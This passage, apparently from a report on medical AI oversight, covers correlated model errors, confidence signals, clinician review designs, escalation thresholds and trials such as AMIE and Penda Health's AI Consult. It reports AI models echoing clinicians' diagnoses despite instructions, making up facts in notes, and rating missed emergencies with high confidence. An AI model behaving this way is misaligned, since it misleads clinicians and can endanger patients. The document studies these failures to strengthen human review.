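Averaging several models protects against any one model's errors, but only to the extent that the models make different mistakes. Suppose each of three models is wrong in 100 of 1,000 cases, and a light turns green when all three give the same answer. If their errors are independent, all three will be right in 729 cases and wrong in one, so about 1 green light in 730 is false. Now suppose each model is still wrong in 100 cases, but 50 of these are difficult cases that lead all three to the same wrong answer, and their other errors are independent. The light then turns green in about 858 cases and is wrong in about 50 of them, or 1 in 17.

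There is good reason to expect two models to make some of the same errors. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) describes a classic software experiment in which 27 versions of a program, written independently by different teams, failed together far more often than chance predicted. It also cites a comparison on 2,133 vignettes in which LLMs' errors differed more from physicians' errors than from those of other LLMs. A second model is therefore likely to be a weaker check on an LLM than a doctor.

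Models can also make the same error because they are given the same input. If the breathless woman never mentions her knee operation, all three models will rate the answer without that information, and they may all confirm anxiety as the cause with full confidence.

The traffic-light trial probably understated this problem. The researchers planted the errors, so GPT-5.1 was rating mistakes it hadn't made. In ordinary use, it would be rating its own mistakes, alongside two models that may have learned from much the same medical text.

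Clinicians can make the same error as the system. If the GP already suspects anxiety, a green light removes any doubt that might have led to an examination. Neither RAIR nor RSR would include the resulting error.

Amoei and colleagues propose that each hospital measure this overlap before adopting a system. A hospital already running the model in the background to estimate its error rate only has to add a count of the cases in which the model and the clinician are both wrong. In their worked example of 1,000 cases, only the clinician is wrong in 80, only the model in 60, and both in 15. If the errors were independent, both would be wrong in about 7 cases, so the overlap is about twice what would be expected by chance.

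The paper suggests rejecting a model if the overlap exceeds a limit such as 1.2 times the chance level. That seems too strict as a general rule. In the example, the model is right in 80 of the 95 cases that clinicians get wrong, so it could still correct most of their errors. The limit is also hard to test. By the paper's calculation, a pair with independent errors would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000. The count of shared errors is more useful for deciding how much assurance a green light may give, particularly if the hospital looks at the dangerous diagnoses separately.

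### Choosing, testing and withdrawing a signal

A team that wants to show how confident its system is can follow these steps. The team decides separately when low confidence should send a case to a person.

1. Compare several possible signals on the same cases. Candidates include the model's stated percentage, its internal probabilities if the supplier provides them, and agreement with other models. The other models should answer the case before they see the recommendation. Amoei and colleagues cite a trial in which an LLM repeated all of the clinician's listed diagnoses in 48% of sampled cases when it answered second and 3% when it answered first.

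2. Count the errors at each level of confidence, using the clinic's own cases. About 100 wrong answers are enough to estimate the share that the signal flags to within ten points either way. If the system is wrong 5% of the time, that takes about 2,000 cases. The team should also remove a decisive fact, such as a recent operation, from some cases and see whether confidence falls. If answers marked as doubtful are not clearly worse than the rest, the signal should not go on the screen.

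3. Define each level by what the test found. "Green" could mean that 2 in 100 such answers were wrong at this clinic, which tells a GP more than a percentage the model gave itself. For an answer like "anxiety, 85%", the display should also say what the other 15% contains, because a modest chance of a clot is a reason to act.

4. Name the source of the doubt and a next step. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) gives 2 points out of 5 to a generic "please consult a doctor" and 3 to a reply that says what is missing, such as a chest X-ray. Full marks require separating what is established from what is only possible and, where relevant, proposing a proportionate way to find out. For the breathless woman, a good version would be "I can't rule out a blood clot without knowing whether you've had surgery recently. If you have, go to hospital now."

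5. Try the exact phrases on users. In a trivia task reported in *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 52% of the time when it began "I'm pretty sure it's" and 84% when it began "I'm pretty confident it's". All the percentages are multiples of four, which suggests as few as 25 responses per phrase, but a gap that large between near-synonyms is worth checking for.

6. Test the signal against a shuffled copy of itself. One group sees no signal, one sees the real one, and one sees the same colours assigned to vignettes at random. If the shuffled colours raise RSR as much as the real ones, the signal is only making people wary. The team should compare RAIR as well, and look separately at the wrong answers marked green.

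7. Decide before launch what would lead to withdrawal, and who can order it. If green answers should be wrong 2% of the time, a random sample of 400 will contain about 8 errors, and 16 or more would turn up by chance less than once in 100 samples. A new version of any model involved, including those that only rate the answers, calls for a fresh test. When the team removes a signal, it has to tell users, because people who have learned to check only the red answers may take a screen without colours to mean that nothing needs checking.

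## Designing the clinician's review

A confidence signal can show which answers deserve a check, but a clinician still has to check them. Hospitals often plan for this by requiring a clinician to approve whatever the AI produces. But clinicians are likely to review its output badly if they lack information, time, competence or power.

A clinician reviewing an AI's output needs information that didn't come from the AI, enough time, competence, and the power to change the outcome, for example by phoning the patient or ordering a test. A mandatory "approve" button provides none of these. If a chatbot's summary of the breathless woman omits her knee operation, a GP who reads only the summary will miss it too. Time is often short, as it was for the specialists who spent 15 seconds on each of PreA's referral reports. Competence isn't enough on its own, since Sánchez notes that experienced radiologists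 made fewer errors after wrong suggestions but still made some.

A study from outside medicine suggests that people may trust an AI's output without checking it further, even when they are required to approve its work. In *Usable Is Not Enough*, Islam, Sami and colleagues (2026) built a tool that drafts scientific literature reviews and requires the user to approve the search strategy, the choice of papers and the final report. After about 15 minutes with the tool, 22 of 63 users (35%) reported high trust in its summaries without further human checking. Users who trusted it more also tended to expect larger time savings, though the correlation was weak (0.30).

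The study measured attitudes and didn't record what anyone checked, so it doesn't show that 22 people approved drafts unread. But these users had just worked through the checkpoints, and many still saw little need to check. Islam and colleagues conclude that designers should decide how much verification each checkpoint requires, instead of assuming that users will verify a draft because there is a checkpoint.

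### Who answers first

A clinician can see the AI's answer before forming a view, or commit to a view first. Either way, the software can then show the two answers side by side so the clinician can examine where they differ.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, compared the two orders. Seventy US physicians, nearly all in internal medicine, worked through up to six vignettes in an hour with a customised version of GPT-4. One group of 27 saw the AI's diagnoses and suggested next steps before giving their own. The other 43 answered first, using resources such as PubMed and Google, then pasted the case and their answers into the system. Both groups could also see a synthesis that marked agreements and disagreements between the two assessments and criticised each diagnosis.

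| Who diagnosed the case | Mean score | Mean time per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physician with ordinary resources | 75% | not reported |
| Physician first, then AI | 82% | 11.5 minutes |
| AI first, then physician | 85% | 10.5 minutes |
| AI alone | 87% | not applicable |

Physicians scored higher than with ordinary resources in both workflows, by 6.8 percentage points when they answered first (95% confidence interval 4.0 to 9.6) and 9.9 points when the AI did (4.7 to 15). The 75% comes from the first answers of the physicians who committed before seeing the AI, so some of their gain may come from taking a second look. The three-point gap between the workflows could easily be chance. The AI alone didn't differ significantly from the physicians who used it. (The abstract gives its score as 90%, which is the median.)

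Physicians who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16) than those who saw it second on the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient. This is a weak reason to consider showing the AI first. When an AI scores 87%, almost any workflow that makes physicians follow it more will raise their scores, much as the more persuasive version did better in the invented hospital audit. Everett and colleagues planted no errors and didn't report separately how physicians responded to right and wrong advice, so the trial can't show which order better helps them resist a bad answer.

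Among the physicians who answered before consulting the AI, scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after the consultation and fell in 12. Eleven of the 12 falls were by one point out of four, while 29 of the rises were by two points or more. In these vignettes, the second opinion did far more good than harm, although losing one point could still mean not ordering the right test.

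Having the physician answer first created a different problem. In the trial mentioned earlier, the model often repeated all of the physician's diagnoses when it answered second, even though it was instructed to disregard the physician's answers. In a sample of 29 cases from each group, the AI's next steps also overlapped completely with the physician's in 52% of cases when the physician answered first, compared with 24% when the AI did. If the physician takes this repetition as confirmation, the AI's second opinion is worse than none.

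Software can keep the clinician and the model from influencing each other's first answers by having the model answer from the case alone and hiding its result until the clinician has committed to an answer. However, physicians who answered first took about a minute longer per case, a difference that could be due to chance. When the researchers excluded six participants who hadn't followed the instructions, the difference grew to 92 seconds and was statistically significant.

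The value of the comparison step itself is still uncertain because the trial had no group without the synthesis. Everett and colleagues credit the collaborative design because, in an earlier trial with the same vignettes, physicians using plain GPT-4 did barely better than those without it. But 32% of the physicians in the earlier trial had never used generative AI, compared with 8% in this one.

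Designers also can't assume that clinicians will discuss disagreements with the AI just because they can. A third of those who answered first never typed anything to the AI beyond the required input, though all of them changed an answer after reading its output. In about 10% of second-opinion cases, the model failed to display the synthesis. If that comparison matters, the software should build it every time instead of relying on a prompt to produce it.

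### Clinicians who commit too firmly

Clinicians who answer first may also anchor on their own answer. Cabitza and colleagues distinguish misuse, which is giving up a right answer after wrong advice, from disuse, which is keeping a wrong answer after right advice. In their six studies, where clinicians always answered first, disuse was more common.

The paper reports both tendencies as odds ratios. Converted to percentages, they mean that clinicians resisted roughly 82% to 86% of the wrong advice (RSR) but accepted only about 33% to 36% of the corrections (RAIR). These are ranges because the text and the summary table give slightly different pooled values. Accuracy rose by 3.5 points in the pooled results, though the abstract gives the increase as two points.

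Two of the six studies differed sharply in how readily clinicians changed their minds. Twelve radiologists reading knee scans switched to the AI's answer in 13% of disagreements, and their accuracy rose by one percentage point. Seven orthopaedic specialists looking for spinal fractures switched in 44%, and their accuracy rose by nine points. By the same rough conversion, both groups kept nearly 90% of their correct answers when the AI contradicted them, but the orthopaedic specialists accepted about three-quarters of the AI's corrections and the radiologists only about 15%. The fracture study had just 12 images, so its figures are uncertain, but they suggest that clinicians can accept more of an AI's corrections without accepting many more of its errors.

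The studies differed in their tasks, specialties and simulated AIs, and it is unclear how much of the disuse came from answering first. A team that adopts this order should still expect clinicians to sometimes keep a wrong first answer when the AI is right, and should measure RAIR as well as RSR before calling the review safe.

### Making clinicians think before they accept

Asking for a first answer is a cognitive forcing function, a design feature that makes people think before they see or accept advice. The idea has roots in medicine and aviation. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) gives the examples of checklists, "diagnostic time-outs" and a requirement to name an alternative before accepting a diagnosis.

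Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos applied the idea to AI advice in 2021. Their forcing designs reduced over-reliance more than explanations did, but users tended to find the most effective designs frustrating or cumbersome. User ratings are therefore a poor guide to which design works best, just as they are a poor guide with sycophancy.

Clinical results since then are mixed. The traffic-light cue in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* raised physicians' scores. But *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a 373-participant study of psychiatric decisions about the risk of violence, in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations. The designs did worst with people who don't much enjoy effortful thinking, who may need the most help.

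In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2025) tried adding friction only when doctors seemed too trusting. Each doctor diagnosed 30 synthetic patients. For each patient, the doctor chose a diagnosis, saw a simulated AI's answer and confidence, chose again, learned the right answer, and rated trust in the AI from 0 to 10. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They accepted 32% of its corrections when their trust was low and 60% otherwise.

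The researchers then had the system respond to these ratings by giving reasons its answer might be wrong when trust was high, and reasons supporting it when trust was low. This cut inappropriate reliance by up to 38% across the doctors and a group of laypeople answering science questions. Forced pauses also reduced over-reliance, but not under-reliance.

A hospital would struggle to copy this system. It depended on asking for a trust rating after every case, and the researchers could not reliably predict trust from behaviour alone. The doctors also found out within seconds whether the AI had been right, whereas a GP may find out weeks later or never.

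Liu and Wu (2026) added friction at the point where the physician and the AI disagreed. In *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, 96 physicians gave a first diagnosis for each of ten vignettes and then saw GPT-5.2's diagnosis and reasons. If the two diagnoses differed, the physicians could revise theirs. The four groups of 24 differed only in what they read on screen about responsibility.

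| Message about responsibility | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 59.2% |
| The physician is fully responsible | 59.6% |
| Physician and AI share responsibility equally | 49.6% |
| Responsibility prompts triggered by disagreement | 71.7% |

Telling physicians they were fully responsible had no measurable effect, which is consistent with earlier difficulty in using accountability to make pilots more careful. Prompts at the point of disagreement raised accuracy by 12.5 points over no message (95% confidence interval 4.3 to 20.7). Physicians in the equal-responsibility group changed their answers about as often as those who received prompts, but their final accuracy was 22 points lower. The prompts therefore seem to have affected which answers physicians changed, not just how many.

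The result is promising but needs repeating. The groups were small, and Liu and Wu didn't report results separately for right and wrong advice, so it is unclear whether the prompts helped physicians accept corrections, resist errors or both. They also warn that physicians may stop noticing the prompts. *Who Does What?* cites research in which forcing functions led to alert fatigue and made automation bias worse.

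Prompts of this kind also miss errors that the physician and the AI share. When the two agreed, the software went straight to the next case. If the GP and the chatbot both wrongly settle on anxiety, the GP will see no prompt to reconsider.

### Review before release

A stricter arrangement withholds the AI's advice from the patient until a physician approves it. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) tested this with AMIE, Google's experimental system for medical interviews.

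AMIE questions the patient by text but may not offer a diagnosis or treatment advice. A second AI component checks each reply and rewrites any that break this rule. AMIE then writes a structured note and a draft message to the patient. A primary care physician can edit both on one screen, next to the full transcript. The physician either sends the message or arranges a follow-up consultation.

Patient actors played 60 scenarios three times each, once with AMIE, once with an early-career primary care physician, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. All interviewers had to follow the no-advice rule. Twenty experienced physicians then reviewed the notes without knowing who had done each interview.

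In the interview, AMIE covered 64% of the warning symptoms that examiners had listed, compared with 40% and 52% for the two groups of clinicians. Its leading diagnosis was right in 82% of scenarios, compared with 53% for the early-career physicians and 63% for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The comparison favors AMIE because the clinicians had no training in this unfamiliar way of working. Alphabet, Google's parent company, funded the study and employed all its authors.

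The review added less. Reviewers sent AMIE's message, with or without edits, in 93% of scenarios, but their edits made the diagnosis better in about 4 of the 60 scenarios and worse in about 13, according to independent physicians who compared the versions. These physicians also judged that 43% of the messages were not edited appropriately. The leading diagnosis was wrong in about 11 scenarios, yet reviewers held back only four messages. A message with the wrong leading diagnosis may still recommend the right test, so sending one wasn't necessarily a failure of review.

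The scores may also undervalue what the reviewers did. They often shortened AMIE's long notes by deleting the reasons for a diagnosis, which could lower a rating without harming anyone. They consistently corrected facts AMIE had made up, and they often added advice to seek more urgent care. In one case, AMIE overlooked the patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and so rated an inflamed gallbladder as less likely. A reviewer would have to read the transcript, not just the note, to discover that.

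Review took about 60% as much physician time as a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study. That saves time, but a clinic that budgets one minute per case is planning for a much less thorough review. Reviewing AMIE's notes took slightly longer than reviewing the clinicians' notes, probably because AMIE's were wordier. Reviewers found the work demanding, and in interviews they asked for more flexible ways to escalate care and contact the patient.

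Other services make the physician respond much faster. Vedadi and colleagues describe Mo, a chatbot from the French telehealth company Alan. Alan assigns every conversation to a general practitioner, who must rate each reply within 15 minutes and can edit it or take over. Patients get help sooner, but the service can handle only as many conversations as its doctors can watch, and a patient may read a bad reply before anyone corrects it.

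### When review makes answers worse

If the AI is more accurate than the clinician who checks it, the check may introduce more errors than it removes. The AMIE result partly supports this objection, as do studies in which clinicians using an AI do no better than the AI alone. The Everett trial is one such study. Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Consilium*, describe another, a trial of treatment decisions in which physicians with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it but took longer and did not clearly outperform GPT-4 alone.

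In Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), *An auditable conditional-strategy framework for open-ended decision-making in complex lung cancer*, 250 physicians wrote treatment strategies. On a 100-point scale, they averaged 53 points unaided and 66 with the AI system. On the same cases, the AI's own strategies scored 19 points higher than those of the physicians using it.

The scale gives strategies points for stating required items, so a busy physician may lose points by leaving out something obvious. The AI's strategies were shorter, though, so length doesn't explain the gap. Several authors work for Medlinker, which helped develop the system, but an outside panel of senior physicians wrote most of the scoring standard without seeing the AI's output.

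Whether review raises accuracy depends on how often the AI is right (*A*), the share of its errors that the reviewer fixes (*f*) and the share of its right answers that the reviewer spoils (*s*). Review helps if:

$$(1-A)\,f > A\,s$$

Suppose a reviewer changes 2% of the AI's right answers to wrong ones. If the AI is 87% accurate, the reviewer has to fix about 13% of its errors to break even. At 95% accuracy the figure is 38%, and at 98% it is 98%, which no reviewer could realistically manage. As AI improves, routine review becomes harder to justify on accuracy alone.

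epocrates, a medical reference service, reports an article that carries this further and argues that AI alone may soon provide better care than physicians, or physicians who control an AI, on five cognitive tasks. Two of its four authors have money or jobs at stake: one runs a company that operates AI clinics, and the other has invested in both that business and OpenAI. That doesn't make the argument wrong, but it is a reason to look closely at the evidence, which comes mostly from written cases.

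A reviewer's main advantage over an AI is the ability to gather information it doesn't have, as when a GP presses on a patient's sore calf. Written cases remove this advantage. In the Everett trial, the vignette supplied the history, examination and test results, so the physician knew nothing about the patient that the AI didn't. Reviewers are therefore more likely to improve on a strong AI when they add information than when they give a second opinion on the same text.

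Better scores may also fail to help patients. NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026) reports that an AI tool improved the quality of frontline clinicians' decisions without significantly changing short-term patient outcomes. If clinician review lowers a vignette score by a few points, the effect on patients might be just as small, or it might take longer to appear.

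The formula also counts every error equally. If missing a clot does 20 times as much harm as an unnecessary blood test, a reviewer who catches clots can be worth having even if they lower average accuracy. A hospital may also have to keep a reviewer regardless of the formula's result. AMIE's developers built their system around a physician because many jurisdictions reserve individual diagnosis and treatment for licensed professionals.

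The hospital can still decide what the reviewer does. A sensible rule for a strong AI is to let reviewers freely add a missing fact, ask for a test or raise the urgency, but require them to give a reason from the case before they replace the diagnosis or lower the urgency. The hospital can then have independent clinicians compare a sample of the AI's drafts with the final versions, and count separately the errors reviewers corrected and the correct answers they made wrong. If reviewers do more harm than good by this measure, even after dangerous errors are given extra weight, the hospital should limit review to the cases where it helps, much as some mammography programmes give riskier scans an extra reader.

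### A review for the breathless patient

Suppose the woman with the sore calf contacts her GP's practice through its chatbot during the day. (At eleven at night, she couldn't wait for the queue to open in the morning, so the system would need an urgent route that bypasses it.) The chatbot asks about her symptoms, recent operations and leg pain, but says nothing about the cause. It tells her that a clinician will reply and by when.

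The GP first sees the patient's own words and medical record, with the knee operation from three weeks ago at the top. Before any AI diagnosis appears, the GP enters a leading diagnosis and the most dangerous condition not yet ruled out. This might take 20 seconds. Meanwhile, the model assesses the case without seeing the GP's answer.

The screen then shows the two assessments side by side. If the GP wrote "anxiety" and the model ranked a clot first, the GP sees the two facts behind the disagreement, the operation and the calf. Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma describe three approaches to such disagreements in the academic debate: defer to the AI, overrule it, or ask a second human. For a possible clot, the GP can arrange an urgent assessment before trying any of these, because new evidence will settle the question better than arguing about who is more reliable. If the GP still wants to send the patient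 home, a second clinician looks at the case.

Agreement is harder to check, because a prompt triggered by disagreement would never appear if both answers were anxiety. For a short list of dangerous symptoms, including new breathlessness, the software should show one question whether or not the answers agree: "What makes a clot unlikely in this patient?" The GP has to answer with a finding, such as an examination result, and can't release a reassuring message just by ticking a box. GPs may learn to paste in a stock phrase, so the practice should read a sample of the answers.

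The same screen lets the GP call her, book a same-day examination, request tests or send her to hospital. Without those buttons, a GP with doubts can only reword the message.

The practice also has to pay for the GP's time. If a full text consultation takes ten minutes and review takes 60% of that, 20 reviews take two hours of a GP's day. Before launch, the practice can test this design and a plain approval screen on the same simulated cases, including some where the AI's diagnosis of anxiety is wrong and some where it is right. It should keep the longer review only if GPs using it catch more of the clots the AI missed without sending too many anxious patients to hospital.

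## Deciding when the system must escalate or intervene

No practice has enough GP time to spend several minutes on every chatbot conversation, so it needs a rule for which cases reach a person. Escalation passes a case from the AI to a clinician, or to a more senior or more urgent level of care, as when the breathless woman mentions her sore calf and the chatbot sends the conversation to a duty doctor. Intervention interrupts a user who seems about to make a harmful decision, as when her GP is about to record anxiety and the software shows a warning about the knee operation.

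Escalation fails if nobody is free to take the case, while intervention fails if the user dismisses the warning.

### A threshold for escalation

The earlier account of when people check also gives a rule for escalation, except that *p* is now the real chance of a serious error and not the chance the user perceives. The cost *c* includes the clinician's time and the patient's wait, *d* is the chance that the review catches the error, and *L* is the harm this avoids. Escalation is worthwhile when *p* × *d* × *L* exceeds *c*, so the threshold is:

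$$p > \frac{c}{d \times L}$$

Suppose a review imposes a burden of 2 units, a missed clot does 200 units of harm, and the reviewer catches half of the errors (all invented values). The threshold for escalating is then a missed-clot probability of 2 / (0.5 × 200), or 2%. If the reviewer caught every error, the threshold would be 1%.

A weak reviewer raises the threshold for escalation without making any patient safer. A case with a 1.5% chance of a serious error has an expected harm of 3 units. A perfect reviewer would remove all 3 units, which outweighs the burden of 2 units that escalation imposes. A weaker reviewer would remove only 1.5 units, so escalation would not be worthwhile even though the patient is in the same danger. If the reviewer caught only one error in ten, the threshold would rise to 10%, and a service that followed the rule would escalate very little and leave patients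 below the threshold at risk.

The better response is to improve the review or find another route. Suppose sending the patient straight to hospital has a downside of 10 units and catches 95% of errors. When *p* is 5%, the weak review is better, with a net benefit of 3 units against a net loss of 0.5 for the hospital. When *p* is 20%, the hospital is better, with a net benefit of 28 units against 18 for the review. The two are equal when *p* is about 9%.

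A missed clot does far more harm than a missed cold, so a service needs different thresholds for different conditions. The service should also count in *c* any unnecessary tests and any right answers that reviewers change to wrong ones.

### Triggers

A service can rarely calculate *p* for an individual patient, so it has to rely on triggers, which are observable signs that the chance of error or the possible harm is high.

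| Trigger | Example | First action |
|---|---|---|
| Danger signs | New breathlessness and a sore calf after surgery | Escalate at once, whatever diagnosis the AI favours |
| Low confidence | A signal the clinic has tested marks the answer as doubtful | Send the case to a clinician |
| Missing information | The patient hasn't said whether she has had an operation | Ask, and escalate if she can't or doesn't answer |
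| Conflict between sources | She reports no operations, but her record shows one | Ask about the difference, and assume the more worrying version until it is settled |
| Resistance to urgent advice | She says it's only stress and she'll wait until Monday | Repeat the reason for urgency, ask what is stopping her, and offer a call with a clinician |

Low confidence alone is a poor trigger for escalation. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) tested chatbots on 112 vignettes and asked them to rate their confidence. Of 1,665 ratings, 95.6% were high, including those for all 23 emergencies that the chatbots rated as less urgent than they were, so a low-confidence trigger would have missed all of these errors. Calibrating the ratings on a clinic's own cases might make them more useful, but danger signs should trigger escalation even when the system reports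 high confidence.

The lung cancer system tested by Wang and colleagues offers a model for handling missing information. In one case, a 68-year-old needed continuous oxygen and their cancer might have returned. The system listed the facts that could change the treatment, such as whether a biopsy confirmed the cancer, and kept the more conservative plan while these were unknown. This single example doesn't show that patients did better, but a triage chatbot could likewise keep its more urgent advice until it has the fact that would justify relaxing it.

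### The Mount Sinai test of chatbot triage

The earlier figure, that AI underrated 52% of emergencies, comes from *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026). Researchers at Mount Sinai in New York tested OpenAI's health chatbot two days after its launch in January. They wrote 30 scenarios, each in one version with only symptoms and history and another that added findings such as blood tests. They then made 16 variants of each of these 60 vignettes by changing the patient's race, sex and obstacles to care, and whether a friend or relative had commented on the symptoms. This gave 960 responses.

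Three physicians decided how urgent each case was. Half of the vignettes had a single right level of urgency.

| Right level of urgency | Vignettes | Responses at the right level |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 8 | 35.2% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 8 | 93.0% |
| See a doctor within 24 to 48 hours | 10 | 76.9% |
| Go to the emergency department | 4 | 48.4% |

The chatbot underrated the emergency in 33 of 64 responses (51.6%), each time advising a visit within 24 to 48 hours. It gave overly urgent advice in 64.8% of cases patients could have managed at home, though it sent none of those patients to an emergency department.

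The 51.6% comes from four emergency vignettes covering just two conditions, so it is not a good estimate of how many emergencies the chatbot would miss in general. The chatbot underrated a severe asthma attack in 28 of 32 responses and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, in 5 of 32. In a supplementary test on stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta, it underrated the emergency in none of 128 responses. Pooling all six conditions would give 17%, so the figure depends heavily on which emergencies the tester chooses.

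In its explanations for the asthma cases, the chatbot identified a raised carbon dioxide level as an early sign of failing breathing, then discounted it because the patient could still speak in full sentences. Girish Nadkarni, one of the researchers, told Riddle that the chatbot had trouble when there was an "element of time", meaning it misjudged how long a patient could wait. A danger-sign trigger should therefore respond to the sign itself, even when the model discounts it because of reassuring facts.

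The test also gives some indirect evidence about users who resist urgent advice. In cases with two acceptable levels of urgency, remarks such as "My friend said it's nothing serious" raised the share of changed recommendations from 3.3% to 13.3%. Most changes were towards less urgent care, as reported in the abstract, but only narrowly (21 of 40), and some of the remarks were false alarms rather than reassurance. Nearly all the changed recommendations were still acceptable. Ramaswamy and colleagues didn't test what happens when a user argues with urgent advice. Until someone does, a cautious rule is to let new facts about the symptoms lower the urgency, but not to lower it because of a relative's opinion.

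The chatbot's banner linking to a US suicide crisis line appeared erratically, showing up for only 4 of 14 vignettes about suicidal thoughts. For a 27-year-old who had thought about taking a lot of pills, it appeared in all 16 responses when the message described only symptoms and in none of the 16 when the message also included normal test results. Normal blood tests don't make someone safe from suicide, so designers should test whether irrelevant reassurance like this can switch off a warning.

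OpenAI spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study's design was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios". According to Medical Economics, the company said it built the product for conversations with follow-up questions, not for a single recommendation from a single message. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) similarly criticizes the study's prompt, which required the chatbot to answer with one of four letters, banned clarifying questions and told it to use only the information in the message.

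The objection is a fair criticism of the percentage. In an ordinary reply, a chatbot could advise seeing a doctor tomorrow but going to hospital tonight if breathing gets worse, which is safer than answering only with the letter for "24 to 48 hours". But follow-up questions don't fully resolve the concern, because in half of the asthma responses the chatbot already had the test results and still underestimated the urgency of most cases. Real patients also tend to describe their symptoms less completely than clinicians do.

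Newer models still underrate some urgent cases. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, advice on high-risk respiratory questions was not urgent enough in 4 of 50 responses from ChatGPT-5.5, 8 of 50 from Gemini 3.5 Flash and 11 of 50 from Grok 4.1. Even the lowest rate, 8%, is four times the invented threshold of 2%. Under that threshold, a service should send every high-risk respiratory case to a clinician, however good the chatbot's answer looks.

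### Interrupting clinicians at Penda Health

Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya, has tested intervention on a large scale. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who train for three years and then complete a one-year internship. Its tool, AI Consult, sends the visit record to GPT-4o each time the clinician finishes a section, such as the history or the diagnosis. The tool then shows one of three colours:

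- **Green:** a tick, which means no concerns.
- **Yellow:** a bell, which the clinician can open or ignore.
- **Red:** a pop-up about a serious problem, which the clinician must acknowledge before continuing.

The clinician makes the final decision in every case. An intervention can also lead the clinician to escalate. Njeri, a clinician, told Michigan Public (2026) that the tool had prompted her to refer a child to a specialist, and that without it the child "would have just gone home".

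Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied 39,849 visits to 15 of the clinics. Penda had randomly assigned about half of its clinicians to use the tool. For the others, it ran silently and recorded the alerts they would have seen. Independent physicians then rated the notes from a sample of visits without knowing which clinicians had used the tool.

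With AI Consult, diagnostic errors fell by 16% (about 5.5 fewer per 100 visits) and treatment errors by 13% (about 7 fewer). Patients did not clearly benefit. About a week later, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Some of the fall in errors may reflect better record-keeping, because the raters saw only the notes and clinicians with the tool wrote longer ones. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

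The red alerts had little effect at first. In both groups, 35% to 40% of visits ended with a serious problem still flagged, although only one group could see the flags. The software often gave its advice too late, so Penda made it faster. Penda also had colleagues coach each other and showed clinicians how often they left problems unresolved compared with their peers. The share of visits ending with a serious problem still flagged then fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the rest. A buyer who installs the software without this work may get much less from it.

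The extra care lengthened the median visit from 13.0 minutes without the tool to 16.4 minutes with it. For a clinician who sees 30 patients a day, that adds roughly 100 minutes.

The final colour was a useful but imperfect guide to whether the physicians would find an error.

| Final colour for that part of the visit | Diagnostic error | Treatment error |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 46% | 68% |
| Yellow | 35% | 54% |
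| Green | 21% | 34% |

The physicians often disagreed about what counted as an error, so these rates are rough. Even so, a clinician shouldn't take a green tick as proof that the diagnosis is right. The colours didn't distinguish good choices of tests from bad ones at all.

Two patients died in cases where the tool had produced red alerts. One was a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat, whose clinician was in the group that couldn't see alerts. The other was an infant with low oxygen whose clinician had the tool, but at that early stage the pop-ups did not appear reliably and Penda was not yet tracking whether clinicians acknowledged them. Korom and colleagues judged both deaths potentially preventable if clinicians had seen and followed the alerts. A clinic that runs an AI silently to measure its accuracy should therefore decide in advance whether someone will read the most serious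 alerts while patients can still be helped.

A later trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, tested whether patients do better when clinicians use AI Consult. It randomised 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and followed their patients for 14 days. Treatment counted as a failure if a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. This happened to 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the control group.

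The raw failure rate was slightly lower in the control group, but after adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds ratio for failure was 0.77 in favour of the tool (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). Adjustment matters because the two groups had different mixes of clinics, with one clinic supplying 1,088 patients to the AI group and only 401 to the control group. The adjusted estimate is about 5 fewer failures per 1,000 patients, plausibly between 13 fewer and 1 more. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, so it was too small to confirm a benefit of this size.

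Clinicians with the tool were more likely to record an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan, with an odds ratio of about 1.7 for each. The trial started four days after the first study ended, in many of the same clinics, so some clinicians in the control group may already have learned from AI Consult. That would make the difference between the groups look smaller.

A panel of Kenyan family physicians also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. They rated the advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 918 cases, and as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 42. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. At least 150 of those 232 ignored alerts gave advice that the panel rated as safe and appropriate, because only 82 of the 1,000 alerts did not get that rating.

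The panel judged 716 of the clinicians' 1,000 responses unjustified, far more than the 232 in which clinicians ignored the advice completely. In at least 289 of the unjustified responses, the clinician must have followed only part of the advice. A dashboard that counts any change after an alert as a success would therefore hide much of the under-reliance.

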